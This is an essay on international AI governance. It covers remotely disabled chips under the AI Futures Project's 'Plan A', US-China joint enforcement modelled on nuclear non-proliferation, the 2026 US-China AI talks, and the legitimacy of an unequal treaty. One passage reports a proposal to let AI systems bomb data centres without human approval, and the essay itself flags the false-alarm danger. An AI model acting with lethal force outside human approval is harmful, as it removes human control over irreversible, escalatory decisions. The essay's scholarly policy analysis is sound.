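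A chip switch could use digital signatures. Each American chip would contain a Chinese public key and would run only if it had recently received a message signed with the matching private key, which China would keep secret. Forging the signature would be practically impossible, so a violator would try to alter the chip to skip the check, and it would have the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to work on them. China would also have to trust that Nvidia and TSMC had not built in a way around the switch. Chinese inspectors could take some chips apart, but not the ones in use.

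Engineers would also have to decide how long each code lasts. If a code lasted a month, a violator that had just received one could finish a month-long training run before its chips stopped. If it lasted an hour, a broken connection or a cyberattack on the office issuing the codes could shut down much of a country's economy.

Some expensive machines can be shut off remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its most advanced machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. But ASML builds and services those machines itself, and TSMC has no reason to tamper with them. A switch for use against a rival would have to work on hardware that the rival had designed and guarded.

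Each country would also need equipment to check what the other's chips were doing, and much of it is unfinished. Alexander says it would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would cost a few billion dollars initially and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection, as not started or not on track.

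Modifying existing data centres so that they can answer users' questions but not train models is one of the easier tasks, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that parts of it are in progress. The changes may include regularly wiping the chips' memory so that nobody can build up a secret model there. In a first test, the company Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack of chips in a way an outsider could verify, and more than 100 terabytes of memory seem to have escaped the wipe. Cankaya proposes a complete system that rival states could add to existing data centres in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, but calls the proposal a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

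### Whether a government would use its switch

The switches might have to work very quickly. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that in the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. Self-improvement that would have taken a year before the deal would therefore take about two weeks (365/5² days) in 2033 and about 14 hours (365/5⁴ days) in 2040.

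A government that needed a few days to confirm a violation could easily be too late. The violator might copy its new model to another site before losing its data centres, or send troops to defend them. It might also have disabled the switches in advance.

Davidson worries most that the injured country could use its switch but would decide not to. As under MAIM, the country enforcing the deal has to strike first, so its fear of retaliation protects the violator.

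Suppose a government would be worse off by K without its new data centres, and by X if its rival's project ended in disaster. If it is certain that the switch would stop the project and that the rival would retaliate against those data centres, using the switch is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is greater than K/X. If K is 5% of X, any chance above 5% is enough. But K grows as the economy comes to depend on AI. If K reached 40% of X, the government would tolerate any project it thought less than 40% likely to end in disaster.

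K could become enormous. A violator with its factories intact could soon replace its data centres, so Plan A also puts chip factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy. Davidson calculates that enforcing the deal would mean destroying most of the physical economy. As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin both economies before anyone could intervene.

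Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and wants it to be so that governments use the switch only to prevent something worse. If an American company announced a safe way to build superintelligence and other countries thought the company was probably right, they might let it go ahead. Kokotajlo considers even this better than the present course, because everyone would have had several years to examine the evidence. For smaller disputes, governments would have to rely on tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. Like MAIM, Plan A's switches would therefore deter only what a rival found intolerable, and would do little to stop a modest violation of an agreed limit.

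Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, the race would resume with about as many chips as before, and building more would take time. Kokotajlo would be happy with this version too, though he points out that governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

### Blackmail and false alarms

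A country that could shut down its rival's data centres might threaten to do so over a tariff or over Taiwan. Kokotajlo replies that such threats would rarely be believable, because the country would expect to lose its own data centres in return. But the same expectation also discourages it from enforcing the deal. A milder switch that let China pause one American data centre for a day would be more useful both for responding to small violations and for blackmail.

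Kokotajlo's reply assumes that both countries would suffer about equally. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's. China could then gain an advantage by destroying everyone's data centres. Each government would also have to worry that an unstable leader might someday take power in the other country.

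Friedman thinks such exposed and valuable data centres would tempt governments to strike first in a crisis or a false alarm. This danger seems smaller than with vulnerable nuclear missiles, because a country does not need its data centres to retaliate. If China stopped sending codes to American chips, the United States could still stop sending codes to Chinese ones. The temptation to strike first would be much greater if one side suspected the other was about to disable its switches.

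Plan A has no formal procedure for settling a dispute before it gets that far. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would resolve such disagreements. One of Plan A's authors replied that a better procedure would be welcome, but that the deal would improve on the present situation even without one. MIRI's draft treaty has detailed procedures, but the United States and China can each block them, so adding similar ones to Plan A might not help much.

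### Chips from before the deal

The switches would not cover every chip. Davidson notes that countries would keep some computing power in "cold storage", safe from their rivals, at the levels they had before the deal. The United States would hold 80% of this reserve and China 8%. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power by 2040 and China has 20%. If both used their switches, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Enforcing the deal would therefore set China back badly, and the United States would have a much larger lead if the deal collapsed.

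Plan A is meant to restore the balance that existed before the deal, but that would leave the United States with plenty of chips. A million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, and American companies already own several times that much computing power. Switches on new chips could prevent a broken deal from leading to an even faster race. To enforce a fixed limit such as MIRI's, both countries would also need to put switches on their existing chips or destroy them.

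### Whether either government would accept

China is already wary of foreign shut-off switches. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the company's H20 chips could be tracked and disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that building them in would help hackers. Under Plan A, the United States would have to accept such switches too.

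Plan A also makes China much stronger than it is today by giving it a larger share of the world's chips and access to American research. Friedman expects Washington to reject these terms and Beijing to see any deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed and nobody used the switches, China would have a far better chance of winning the race than it has now.

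Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. China may want one once it realises that it cannot catch up. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China is unlikely to conclude this, since it trails by perhaps eight months in AI and leads in batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies.

Even a willing American president could not simply move the data centres, which belong to private companies. Friedman points out that Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario's own estimate of the chance of Plan A or something like it is 5% to 20%. Friedman cites the scenario's estimate that, if it happened, it would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

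### The countries that would host the data centres

Kokotajlo is not committed to Canada and Mongolia as hosts, and expects many countries to want the data centres. Mongolia, which has practically no AI industry, could ask for money, a share in the data centres and the right to see what they were doing. Being able to destroy them would also give it some power over how AI develops. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, was less sure and could imagine protesting as a Canadian citizen. Friedman complains that the plan treats both countries as convenient places on a map.

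Chinese troops would have to enter Mongolia to seize an American data centre there. Without Mongolia's consent, that would be a use of force against its territory, which the UN Charter forbids. Mongolia would presumably have to consent in advance, and it could not stop the Chinese army if it later withdrew its consent.

Davidson suggests keeping American forces out of Mongolia and the surrounding region so that they cannot defend the data centres. But Mongolia has built ties with the United States to counterbalance China and Russia, its only neighbours, and it might have to give up the regular peacekeeping exercise it hosts with American troops.

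Canada would have to let American soldiers in. Canadian voters might oppose this, because President Trump said repeatedly in 2025 that Canada should become the 51st state.

A data centre with a million H100s would also need about a gigawatt of electricity, and all of Mongolia's power stations together could produce less than two gigawatts in the mid-2020s. If Mongolia built new power stations and the deal then collapsed, those stations would lose their main customer. If it bought the electricity from China instead, China could shut down the data centre by cutting the power.

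A third AI power would make it even harder to decide where to put data centres. According to Davidson, if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would probably have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States alone could then no longer stop a European violation, and China and Europe might break the deal together.

Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who would be able to destroy which data centres, and would not want North Korea to be able to destroy all of them. A host country such as Mongolia would have some leverage, as the Netherlands does through ASML. But other countries need ASML to keep working, whereas the United States and China would have planned from the start for the destruction of the data centres in Mongolia.

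## Joint enforcement by the United States and China

Inspections and shut-off switches might hold the United States and China to an AI limit, but a third country could still break it. The two governments could jointly enforce the limit on all other countries. Political scientists call this arrangement a condominium, in which two or more great powers jointly make decisions that bind other states.

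The word "condominium" first meant shared sovereignty over a territory. Britain and France ran the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, in this way from 1906 to 1980, with two police forces, two school systems and a joint court. In a condominium over AI, the United States and China would instead decide together how large a training run any state may carry out, and punish states that exceeded the limit.

### Condominium and the Concert of Europe

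In a condominium, great powers together make rules for other states while remaining separate states and often rivals, and nobody can overrule them. In an alliance, the members promise to help one another, usually against an outside enemy, and their treaty binds only them. Under hegemony, one state leads and weaker ones mostly follow. A world government could overrule every state, including the strongest.

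Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society with common rules even though no government stands above them. In Bull's account, great powers keep order partly by managing their relations with one another and partly by exploiting their superiority over other states. They can exploit that superiority by dominating their own regions, respecting each other's spheres of influence, or acting jointly in a concert or condominium. A joint AI regime would probably mix these methods, with each power handling its own clients and both acting together against the rest.

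In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), Gerry Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for arrangements in which smaller states formally accept that a few powers have special rights, while those powers treat one another as equals. The vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members are a modern example. MIRI's draft treaty would create another with its two-member Executive Council.

Simpson traces the practice to 1815, when Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, which had defeated Napoleon, began to settle European disputes together. The arrangement became known as the Concert of Europe, and France was allowed to join in 1818. When the Belgians rose against their Dutch king in 1830, the five powers decided at a conference in London that Belgium would be independent and neutral. The king rejected their terms. In 1832 Britain and France blockaded Dutch shipping, and a French army drove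 the Dutch garrison out of Antwerp. The king accepted Belgian independence in 1839.

The Concert could do this to the Netherlands but not to Russia. Choi calls a security institution effective if its members cooperate on common problems and, at a minimum, do not fight each other. The Concert was relatively effective by that test for more than three decades, until Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea in 1854.

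### How two powers could bring in the rest

The United States and China would first agree on a limit that both intended to keep. Each would then get its own allies and clients to accept it. This is easier than coercing the other's clients, because a patron already supplies weapons, loans or chips that it can withhold. Finally, the two would refuse supplies to any state that had not accepted the limit. Together they have influence over Nvidia and its foreign suppliers, Huawei, and most of the world's rare earth processing.

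States that deal with both the United States and China can now use one power's offer to seek better terms from the other, as the UAE did when it gave up Chinese technology for American chips. If both powers demanded the same thing, such a state would have no rival offer to bargain with, and both could give less in return for its cooperation.

### How Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons

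Scholars have studied American and Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons more closely than any other modern case. In one theory, the non-proliferation treaty is a cartel through which the nuclear powers forced other states to go without nuclear weapons. In another, it is a grand bargain that most states joined willingly, because they preferred a world in which neither they nor their neighbours had the bomb.

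Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two theories. They argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce a few states, and could do so only because most others complied voluntarily.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 states could build nuclear weapons, preventing this is worth 10 to each superpower, and coercing one state takes effort equivalent to 2 on the same scale. If 34 of the states will abstain as long as the others do, the superpowers have to coerce only six. That takes 12, which is too much for either superpower alone but only 6 each if they share the effort. If no state abstains willingly, the total rises to 80, or 40 each, and the superpowers give up. The 34 willing states also need the superpowers, because they will abstain only if they expect somebody to stop the other six.

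Collusion serves to prevent exploitation as well as to share the burden of enforcement. According to *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholars' reviews (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), each superpower in the theory needed to keep the other from taking advantage of it. If Washington had kept its allies unarmed while Moscow armed its own, American allies would have been at a disadvantage.

The superpowers had not always wanted to cooperate. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, and the United States placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. But France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and China quarrelled with Moscow and tested its own bomb in 1964. Coe and Vaynman argue that both superpowers learned from such experiences how disobedient a nuclear-armed ally can be, and became more willing to bear the burdens of enforcement.

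The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in the forum, is not convinced. He thinks the Soviets worried mainly about a nuclear West Germany, and that the superpowers came to terms because each could by then destroy the other. If Coe and Vaynman are right, joint enforcement of AI limits may require Washington to fear powerful AI in the hands of Britain or Japan, and there is little sign that it does. If Nuti is right, it may be enough for the United States and China to feel vulnerable to each other.

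The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States gave up plans for a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with West German participation, which the Soviet Union had strongly opposed. In August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts of most of the treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which they co-chaired.

They also cooperated in enforcing it. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed this, Western governments pressured South Africa, and no test took place. From 1975 the two superpowers met other suppliers in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. An AI coalition would need a similar group for chips and the machines that make them.

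Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for their theory. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and only nine have them today. Some of the others would no doubt have stopped anyway, but superpower pressure very likely played some part.

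### Which clients the superpowers disciplined

The United States was often harsh with allies that had no other protector. In the mid-1970s it warned South Korea that the alliance was at risk, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of a weapons programme, Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Both governments depended on American protection against a much larger enemy.

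The Soviet Union used its position as a supplier to press North Korea into joining the non-proliferation treaty in 1985, promising it nuclear power stations in return. The Soviet Union collapsed before building them, and North Korea lost both the reward and the patron that might have disciplined it.

How the United States responded to Pakistan's nuclear programme depended on how much it needed Pakistan's help. In April 1979 it cut off aid because of the programme. Eight months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the resistance. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". In 1981 the United States offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990, when Pakistan could already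 build a bomb, the United States cut off aid again.

Israel got gentler treatment throughout. Washington sold it F-4 fighters without requiring it to sign the non-proliferation treaty. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign, as long as Israel did not test or announce a weapon. Moscow was similarly lenient with India, reacting mildly when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. The two countries had signed a friendship treaty in 1971.

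Maddux and Macdonald discuss research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who argue that the United States kept trying to restrain such clients. When it failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it tried to get them to hide the weapons and not test them. Macdonald accepts that the United States went further than people often assume, but suspects that it would have been tougher on states it needed less.

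On this evidence, a power is most likely to discipline a client that depends on its protection and is not currently helping it against the other power. It is also more willing when it expects the other power to be equally strict. Pakistan depended on American protection in 1980, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it was helping the United States against the Soviet Union, and the United States no longer expected the Soviets to be equally strict.

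A patron that sheltered a client's AI project could do more damage than one that sheltered a nuclear weapons programme. Israel's neighbours could tolerate a weapon that stayed in storage, but an AI system that its developers cannot control may be dangerous even if they never announce it. The United States, for example, might find it hard to discipline the UAE soon after easing its access to chips as a reward for helping in the war against Iran.

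### What Barnett and Plan A expect of other states

Barnett thinks governments could plausibly build a system of AI restraint around an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. The two countries are the leading AI developers and the dominant political powers. This approach could become less plausible if AI development spread to more countries, since the agreement would have to satisfy each of them, or if more states stopped aligning with either power. A war between the United States and China would make negotiation almost impossible.

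Barnett expects that other governments might stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, and that researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring. Even a small share of the world's hardware would matter. One per cent of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would be about 200,000, and if they were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

To keep the number of such states small, Barnett recommends allowing chip-making equipment only into countries likely to accept verification later. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which joint enforcement is feasible only while there are few states to coerce.

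The AI Futures Project's Plan A also begins with a deal between the United States and China, but according to 80,000 Hours, one of its four principles is to spread AI widely, so that companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities. This would make it harder for one company or government to seize power. It would also give the United States and China a larger number of capable states to police, and a state with nearly equal AI is much harder to threaten than one that only rents computing power.

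Plan A gives other states some part in deciding what to forbid. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, quotes a rule that bans a training practice if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", generally considers it unsafe. The critique objects that this rule merely lets the United States and China use brute force in a well-informed way.

The scenario does not define clout precisely, but computing power is a reasonable stand-in. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of computing power in 2040 and China has 20%, so the two could carry any decision they agreed on. If they disagreed, China would need support from other states with more than 30% to outvote the United States, and it still could not force the United States to obey.

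*Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes good decisions only by the United States. In it, other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart American plans when they have reason to. This is sensible for most countries, but assuming good decisions by the United States is generous, because its willingness to discipline its friends has varied so much.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Chinese developers build heavily on American advances, so slowing American AI would slow them too. Countries further behind probably depend even more on the leaders' research. They would have less to gain from staying out of an agreement if the leaders stopped producing advances to copy.

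### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare several ways to control a powerful military technology. Under one, which they call NPT+, states that already have the technology keep it, prevent others from getting it, and observe norms about its use. This is the only multilateral option for which they find a strong precedent. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

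Intrusive inspection of every country would address more risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept it. They point out that a state can let inspectors count its explosives without making them less useful, but cyberweapons lose most of their value once a rival knows about them. An inspector who learned how an AI-powered cyberattack worked might help others defend against it.

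Their alternative is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. Many scientists and officials wanted something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the American government, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make bomb material. Any enrichment outside the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to find out why a country was enriching uranium. Similarly, inspectors enforcing an AI monopoly could treat any large training run outside the organisation as illegal, without examining what the model was for.

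Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised version to the United Nations, insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to accept inspection and give up its own programme while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. China might reasonably raise the same objection to a joint laboratory if American companies kept their models until it was ready.

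Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty, and they consider it too early to say which approach is most feasible. They also warn that one country might gain a monopoly without anyone's agreement, through economies of scale or a growing technological lead, which would be hegemony rather than joint rule.

A monopoly run by the United States and China would still need a way to stop either from leaving. The laboratory would need a physical location, and its American and Chinese staff would know its methods. If the partnership broke up, each government could start a national project with most of what the joint one had learned.

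### Where joint enforcement could break down

The nuclear precedent is weakest as a model for limiting the great powers themselves. Washington and Moscow colluded to keep weapons from others while they went on building their own. Their combined stockpiles grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1968, when the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature, to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. A similar arrangement for AI could stop Brazil from training models that the United States and China remained free to train.

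If the United States and China limited themselves, they would still be unable to coerce each other. China could respond to American cheating by letting Huawei sell chips to any country that wanted them, which would end the joint embargo. But this threat would be awkward to carry out, because China would then face other AI powers as well as the United States.

The two governments might also agree to loosen the limits, which MIRI's draft would let them do without anyone else's consent. Secrecy could make it easy for both to cheat quietly. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader suggested restricting advanced research to cleared scientists, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments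 would know it. Each could then run it in secret, and it is unclear what would hold the deal together.

A client can also become too strong to control. In July 1963, as China approached its first nuclear test, President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help to limit the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The United States did not want such an attack. The superpowers did not act together on either occasion, although both had reason to fear a nuclear China.

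The United States and the Soviet Union gave recognition to the nuclear states they could not stop. The non-proliferation treaty counts any country that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as a nuclear power, a group that included Britain, France and China. The Concert of Europe had similarly made room for France. A joint US-Chinese system for enforcing AI limits might have to admit France, Russia or India for the same reason.

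France and China stayed outside the treaty until 1992, even though it recognized them as nuclear powers. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes Charles de Gaulle's complaint that the treaty amounted to "a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers". In the meantime, China helped Pakistan develop its bomb, which undid part of the cartel's work. For AI, the outside suppliers to worry about are the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. They would expect compensation for lost sales and could slow an embargo by enforcing it half-heartedly.

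Coe and Vaynman developed their theory for a world with two superpowers, and Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, warns that an arms race between the United States, China and Russia now encourages other states to seek nuclear weapons. If the great powers no longer cooperate well on nuclear proliferation, which they have managed for almost 60 years, cooperating on a new problem such as enforcing AI limits will be harder.

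### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

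At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the term "AI".

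Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

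Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected it to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The exchange was still pending on November 17, two days before that meeting, and it is unclear whether a separate one took place afterwards. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

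Trump and Xi reached an understanding at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in an interview reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The fuller quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) rules out autonomous AI only for "major military actions". In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

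| Measure | Limit on AI development | Limit on AI use | Announced means of verification or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | No | No | None |
| Incident channel (September) | No | No | None |
| Exchange on testing methods (planned for November) | No | No | None |
| Understanding on military AI (November) | No | Yes, for major military actions | None |

None of these measures would stop a training run, whatever its size. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Only the military understanding limits anything, and it would be very hard to verify because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer or a computer chose a target.

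The talks may still be useful. Barnett recommends that the two governments first tell each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do, and the new dialogue would be a natural place for this. The Cold War hotline dates from June 1963, less than two months before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The non-proliferation treaty took another five years. All three came out of the same interest in avoiding a nuclear war, though the hotline did not cause either treaty.

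The United States and China have shown much less interest in jointly policing other countries. The measures they announced concern their own AI systems and do not cover withholding chips from other countries. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the summit left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The United States is still using its influence over countries such as Malaysia and the UAE to keep chips from China, but joint enforcement would require it to use that influence with China's help.

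## Whether an unequal treaty can be legitimate

If the United States and China jointly enforced an AI limit, countries such as Brazil and Kenya would have to obey rules they had no vote on and could not enforce against either power. Smaller states were in a similar position in 1945, when 50 governments met in San Francisco to write the UN Charter. TIME reported that June that Alfonso García Robles of Mexico had called the veto "a system of order in the forest" for controlling the mice. Historians usually repeat a version in which the new order could stamp out the mice but would not restrain the lions.

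Before the conference, TIME had compared the Security Council's voting rules to a trial. Any seven of the eleven members could indict even a great power, but any of the Big Five could veto the verdict or the sentence. Australia tried to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the smaller delegations that if they defeated the veto, they would also have to report back home that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up a copy as he spoke. All 50 states at the conference went on to sign the Charter with the veto in it.

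Smaller states signed the UN Charter because they preferred an unequal Charter to none, but that did not make every detail unavoidable. According to *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), the number of vetoes and the decisions they covered were still unsettled a few days before the conference ended. The privileges in an AI treaty would be just as open to bargaining.

### The objection, step by step

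An institution is legitimate if it has the right to make rules and others have good reason to obey them beyond fear of punishment. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish having this right from merely being thought to have it. García Robles's complaint, applied to AI, is that an unequal treaty does not have it:

1. A rule binds fairly only if it can be applied to everyone it names.
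2. An AI limit can be applied only to dependent states.
3. Dependent states therefore have no duty to obey it.

A rule can be binding even if it can't be enforced against everyone. A shopkeeper still has to pay tax even if a billionaire has hidden a fortune where no inspector can reach it. In 1955 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that people who benefit when others restrict their freedom under common rules owe those others the same restraint. On this principle, whether the great powers keep to the limit matters much more than whether anybody could force them to. If the United States and China both stopped large training runs, Brazil would have little ground for complaint about their immunity from punishment. If either carried on, Brazil would owe that country nothing under the principle, though it might still owe restraint to countries that complied, such as Kenya.

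Some Americans think AI treaties would instead be unfair to the United States. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and would only hold back the United States. Both complaints come from people who expect to obey while others cheat, so inspections showing that everyone was complying would address much of each.

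With few exceptions, an AI limit can be applied only to dependent states. Great powers can hurt each other in some ways, but a dependent state can rarely hurt a great power. Under MIRI's two-power draft, a dependent state cannot even get a formal finding against one.

Even if a treaty is unfair, a state can have an independent reason to avoid what it bans. Releasing a dangerous virus would be wrong whether or not the treaty against it was fair. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone has the same kind of reason not to build it.

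Buchanan and Keohane call a reason to follow a rule "content-independent" if it applies whether or not one thinks the rule is good. A treaty needs such reasons whenever its rules are debatable. Suppose the Executive Council lowered the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, refused an exemption for a medical model, or decided that ambiguous power readings proved a violation. A dependent state that disagreed would have to defer to the Council's judgment, and it has less reason to defer to a body that cannot judge its own members. The objection therefore weakens the Council's authority much more than it weakens the case for a limit.

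A great power that secretly breaks the limit also weakens its own standing to punish others. An American government with a secret training run would find it hard to justify bombing a Kenyan data centre for doing the same. The Kenyan run would be no safer, though, and countries that had kept to the limit could still object to it.

### A two-power treaty by Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They reject the idea that state consent is enough to make an institution legitimate, since many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject the demand for global democracy, because there is no worldwide public that could run one. Their standard combines consent, three substantive criteria and a set of requirements about information. MIRI's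 draft does well on some parts of this standard and badly on others.

**Consent.** Democratic states that respect rights should consent to the treaty and keep consenting. Many democracies might well sign the MIRI draft, but their ongoing consent would be limited, because the United States and China could amend the treaty without them and a country would have to give up its monitored chips before leaving. Buchanan and Keohane add that a weak democracy hardly joins voluntarily if staying out would do it too much harm. Most countries facing a joint chip embargo would be in that position.

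Minimal moral acceptability requires that the institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence. Refusing to sell AI chips violates none of these rights, but sanctions as harsh as those on Iraq in the 1990s might violate the right to subsistence. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also bans some AI research. They concede that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they expect less of that risk than if AI development continued unchecked.

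To meet the test of comparative benefit, the institution has to provide something that states could not get otherwise, and no feasible alternative should be much better. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes and the treaty prevents its development, the benefit is enormous. A council that voted by majority would be fairer, but the great powers probably wouldn't join it, so it is probably not a feasible alternative.

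Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard of institutional integrity, an institution loses its claim to rule if its conduct departs grossly from its stated goals or its procedures predictably undermine them. Their examples include the IMF in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending standards for countries with powerful patrons, and the Security Council, if its way of making decisions prevents it from stopping mass violations of human rights. The two-power draft is weakest on this standard because its goal is to stop dangerous AI everywhere, but its voting rule lets the two countries most able to build it block any action against themselves.

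**Information and revision.** Outsiders must be able to check how the institution performs and to challenge whom it answers to and on what terms. Accountability is not enough if the institution answers to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body reports everything to Washington and Beijing, while other members get much less. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

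An AI treaty has a reason for some secrecy, since a full inspection report might reveal how to train a dangerous model. But the Council could publish the number of chips inspected, the share of computing time that inspectors could not account for, and its reasons for each penalty without disclosing any algorithms.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution that fails one or two of the substantive criteria might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to correct its faults. The two-power draft could plausibly meet the first two conditions, but it has trouble with the third, because only the United States and China could correct the fault, and they benefit from it.

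Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard of legitimacy for global institutions than philosophers usually set for states, partly because such institutions generally do not wield coercive power. The draft treaty goes further than anything they had in mind. It ought to meet a higher standard than theirs because it encourages its members to sabotage or bomb data centres.

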